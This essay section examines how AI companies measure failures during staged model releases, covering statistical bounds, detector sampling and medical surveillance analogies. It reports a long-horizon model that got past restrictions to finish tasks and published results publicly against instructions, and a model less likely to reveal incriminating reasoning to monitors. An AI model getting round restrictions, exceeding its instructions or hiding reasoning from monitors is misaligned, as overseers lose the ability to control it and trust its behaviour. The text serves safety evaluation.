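Fraser and Bello y Villarino concede that a reasonableness test also has a weakness, because companies have a commercial interest in settling every doubt in favour of the cheaper option. To counter this, they suggest the British test of gross disproportion, with guidance from regulators and a say for the people affected. The adopted Act, as Koessler and colleagues quote it, requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", leaving out the word "reasonably" that was in the Parliament's version. That clause sets no maximum failure rate,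 so a company that wants to test its system against a number must still find one elsewhere or choose its own.

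## Measuring failures during a staged release

A company that can't show by testing that its model meets a limit can release it in stages. It gives access to a small group, counts the failures, and widens access only if there are few enough. Early users make requests that testers did not think of, and because those requests are real, the results can't be skewed by the model recognising a test. This evidence is also cheap for the company to collect because customers pay to use the model, but each failure it counts has already affected someone.

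Suppose the chat model from the earlier examples fails once in 100,000 requests, ten times as often as the company will accept. If the company releases the model to everyone, it fails about 1,000 times on the first day. If the company starts with 1% of the traffic, or a million requests a day, the model fails about ten times, which is enough to show that something is wrong. Starting at 1% prevents about 990 failures, provided that the company notices the ten on the same day. If failures take two weeks to discover, about 140 will have happened by then if the company stayed at 1% of traffic, or about 770 if it moved up to 10% after the first week. A stage should therefore last at least as long as failures usually take to discover.

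### What a clean stage predicts

If the first stage ends without a failure, the rule of three implies that a next stage *k* times as large could still have about 3*k* failures. For example, after a million requests without a failure, a stage of 10 million could have about 30.

The chance that the next stage is also clean may be surprisingly low. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated it for software such as aircraft controls. To represent complete ignorance, they treated every failure rate as equally likely at the start. After *n* clean uses, the probability density of a rate *p* is then about *n* × *e*<sup>−*np*</sup>. At that rate, the chance that the next *kn* uses are clean is *e*<sup>−*knp*</sup>. Averaging over all rates gives:

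chance of a clean next stage = ∫ *n* *e*<sup>−*np*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*knp*</sup> d*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *k*)

A system that has run for a year without failing has only an even chance of running for another year without failing. If the first stage of a release has no failures and the next stage is ten times as large, the chance that the next stage also has none is one in 11, or about 9%.

This result depends heavily on the prior, which Littlewood and Strigini call rather unrealistic. Under that prior, a failure rate between 50% and 51% is as likely as one below 1%, yet nobody would release a system they thought might fail half the time. With the Jeffreys prior, their more general formula gives the square root of the previous answer, or 30% for a tenfold step. An engineer might instead consider each power of ten equally likely, from one failure in a billion requests to one in 1,000. The table compares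 the three priors after a million clean requests.

| Size of next stage | Failures at the 95% bound | Chance of none: all rates equally likely | Chance of none: Jeffreys prior | Chance of none: powers of ten equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 3 | 50% | 71% | 89% |
| 10 million | 30 | 9% | 30% | 62% |
| 100 million | 300 | 1% | 10% | 29% |

A company that is very confident that a much larger stage will pass without a failure must have got most of that confidence from something other than the clean record. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an observer who sees 1,000 hours without a failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million more. Under one of the priors that lead to this conclusion, she already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting that long before the test began.

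Expanding in smaller steps lets a company stop before many failures occur, but it does not make a clean record more likely. Suppose a company expands use of its system about a thousandfold in ten stages, each as large as all earlier use combined. If all failure rates were equally likely at the start, the chance of no failures is about one in 1,000, the same as for a single thousandfold step. If the failure rate is at the 95% bound, the company can expect about three failures in the next stage, compared with about 3,000 in the single step.

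If a stage produces failures, the company can fix their causes, but each fix tends to help less than the last because the most common faults show up first. Littlewood and Strigini analysed test data from a command and control system, in which the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold while the total running time rose nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so failure-free uses before the fix are weaker evidence about the repaired system.

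### Counting failures in live traffic

When Williams and colleagues counted failures in real ChatGPT conversations, they fixed each automatic grader's instructions in advance, so any difference between the forecast and the count could not be due to a changed definition. For privacy and technical reasons, they left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The counts may therefore miss a good deal of misuse, since someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat.

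A sample is also too small to reveal the rarest failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its simulations could be expected to measure. With 100 million requests a day, a failure at that rate happens 500 times daily. A company has to run a detector over all its traffic to find rarer failures, and most of the alarms will be false.

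Suppose the 100 million daily requests lead to 100 failures. The detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Each day it flags 95 failures and about 100,000 harmless answers. At $2 a review, checking every flag costs about $200,000 a day, or $2,100 for each failure found.

OpenAI uses a monitor that rates misbehaviour by coding agents from 0 to 4, reserving 4 for actions that seem to be part of a broader harmful plan. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), every level 4 alarm has been either false or part of an artificial test of the monitor. Such an alarm may still be worth having, but the number of alarms can't be used to compare how often different models pursue such plans. Level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without permission, is more useful for comparison because the monitor raised 34 level 3 alarms for Astra and 73 for GPT-5.6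 Sol in OpenAI's simulated coding tasks.

A company that only wants to know the failure rate doesn't have to review every flag. Most detectors give each answer a score, so the company can divide the flags into bands by score and review a random sample from each, taking a larger share from the bands where failures are more common. Here is one way to allocate 10,000 reviews in the example.

| Detector score | Flagged answers | True failures | Answers reviewed | Failures found, on average | Weight of each |
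|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 60 | 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Medium | 9,000 | 30 | 4,000 | 13.3 | 2.25 |
| Low | 90,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 0.28 | 18 |

The weight is the number of flagged answers that each reviewed answer represents. Adding up the weights of the failures found gives 95 on average, with a typical error of about 11. The review costs $20,000 a day instead of $200,000. Reviewing 10,000 flags chosen at random from all the bands would cost the same, but with a typical error of about 29.

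These reviews can't show how many failures the detector missed. In the example, there are five among 99.9 million unflagged answers. A random sample of 10,000 of those answers would almost certainly contain none, and by the rule of three, that result would still be consistent with up to about 30,000 missed failures. The company needs to learn of some failures in another way, such as through complaints. If users report 20 failures and the detector had flagged 19 of them, its catch rate is probably close to 95%, though it could be as low as 75%. This estimate could be too high if the failures that users notice are also the easiest to detect.

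Sampling also leaves about 21 flagged failures a day unexamined. A company that wants to stop failures as well as count them has to act on every alarm, which inconveniences some users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that when the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may have to review the action before the model continues. For developers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI warns that these interventions will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

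A fall in alarms may mean the model has improved or the detector has become worse at catching failures. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, which the monitors read. If the catch rate in the example fell from 95% to 50%, the company would find 50 failures a day instead of 95, even though the model still failed 100 times a day.

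### Medicine after approval

Drug and vaccine regulators keep monitoring products after approving them because trials are usually too small to reveal very rare harms. They collect reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. Researchers also compare the medical records of people who received a product with those of people who did not.

The rotavirus vaccine RotaShield shows why failures need to be measured during a staged release. Its link with bowel obstruction became clear only after approval. With one extra case for every 10,000 infants vaccinated, a trial that vaccinated 10,000 infants would have had a 37% chance of containing no extra cases. Even if it contained one, researchers could hardly have told it apart from the cases that occur without the vaccine. A million vaccinated infants would have about 100 extra cases, enough to compare with the usual number.

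An AI company has better data on exposure than a drug regulator, because it can log every request, while a regulator may have to estimate how many people took a drug. But the company has worse data on harm. To find misuse as reliably as hospitals find bowel obstructions, it would need police, hospitals and banks to ask about AI use and report what they learn.

### How OpenAI has released models in stages

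OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited use of a model revealed failures that tests had missed. The company had allowed some internal use of the model, which was designed to work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes got past restrictions to finish a task, through sequences of actions that could each look acceptable. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and built a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging one action at a time.

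OpenAI then replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It restored limited access, and on 20 July 2026 it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

This is good evidence that a small stage can find failures that tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs worked. OpenAI had designed the safeguards after studying these failures, so the replay did not test them on new cases. OpenAI also notes that the model did not always repeat its misbehaviour when rerun on the same task. The clean weeks might be stronger evidence, but OpenAI does not say how many sessions they included, so nobody outside the company can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

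The model affected people outside the company even though it was deployed only internally. OpenAI had told the model to post the results of one task only in the company's internal chat, but the model also published them on a public website for sharing code. OpenAI quickly took down the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public programming contest cited it. The results were harmless and apparently useful, but if they had been dangerous, OpenAI would have removed them too late to stop others from seeing them.

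OpenAI also released Astra in stages. Inside the company, it required the model to pass alignment tests, then restricted its use for an initial period before giving it to more staff as a coding agent. A limited set of outside organisations received it on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT customers and developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI planned to extend the advanced cyber access, at first reserved for a few testers, to more people doing defensive work.

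A few days is long enough to notice frequent failures, but probably not to notice a crime that takes weeks to plan. The first users were also unlikely to be typical. Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards* reports that they included cybersecurity customers, who have much less reason than criminals to misuse the model. If no failures occurred among these customers, that would be some evidence about accidents but very little about misuse. But the staged release was not only for measuring failures. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says that OpenAI started with businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and an unrepresentative first group makes sense for that purpose.

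On 9 September, OpenAI added a caution to Astra's system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. *Path to Astra* does not specify how many uses without a failure would justify wider access, or how many failures would reverse it. Setting both numbers before the first stage would make it harder for a company to explain away a bad result when customers are waiting for the next stage.

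### Failures that cannot be undone

Staged release works for failures that a company can notice and contain and that the people affected can survive, but it offers no protection when a single failure is irreversible. The $100 billion failure that happens once in 10 trillion requests has only about a three in a million chance of occurring during a month at 1% of the chat model's traffic, so a month without it is almost no evidence about its risk.

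A small first stage reduces the chance of disaster while it lasts, because it involves fewer uses. The company can use that time to look for near misses or common faults that might lead to something worse. But the lack of a disaster doesn't justify expanding the release without other evidence that the larger stage will be safe.

An organization can sometimes limit the harm a failure would cause. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. They cite a British nuclear guideline under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it was needed, so plants needed separate protection as well. A hospital that uses a software agent can apply the same idea by keeping a backup of patient records that the agent can't reach. Staff can then restore any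 records the agent deletes, so the hospital can safely run a trial on one ward to learn how often this happens. A chat model's developer can't take back a working weapon design once it has reached someone who wants to use it.
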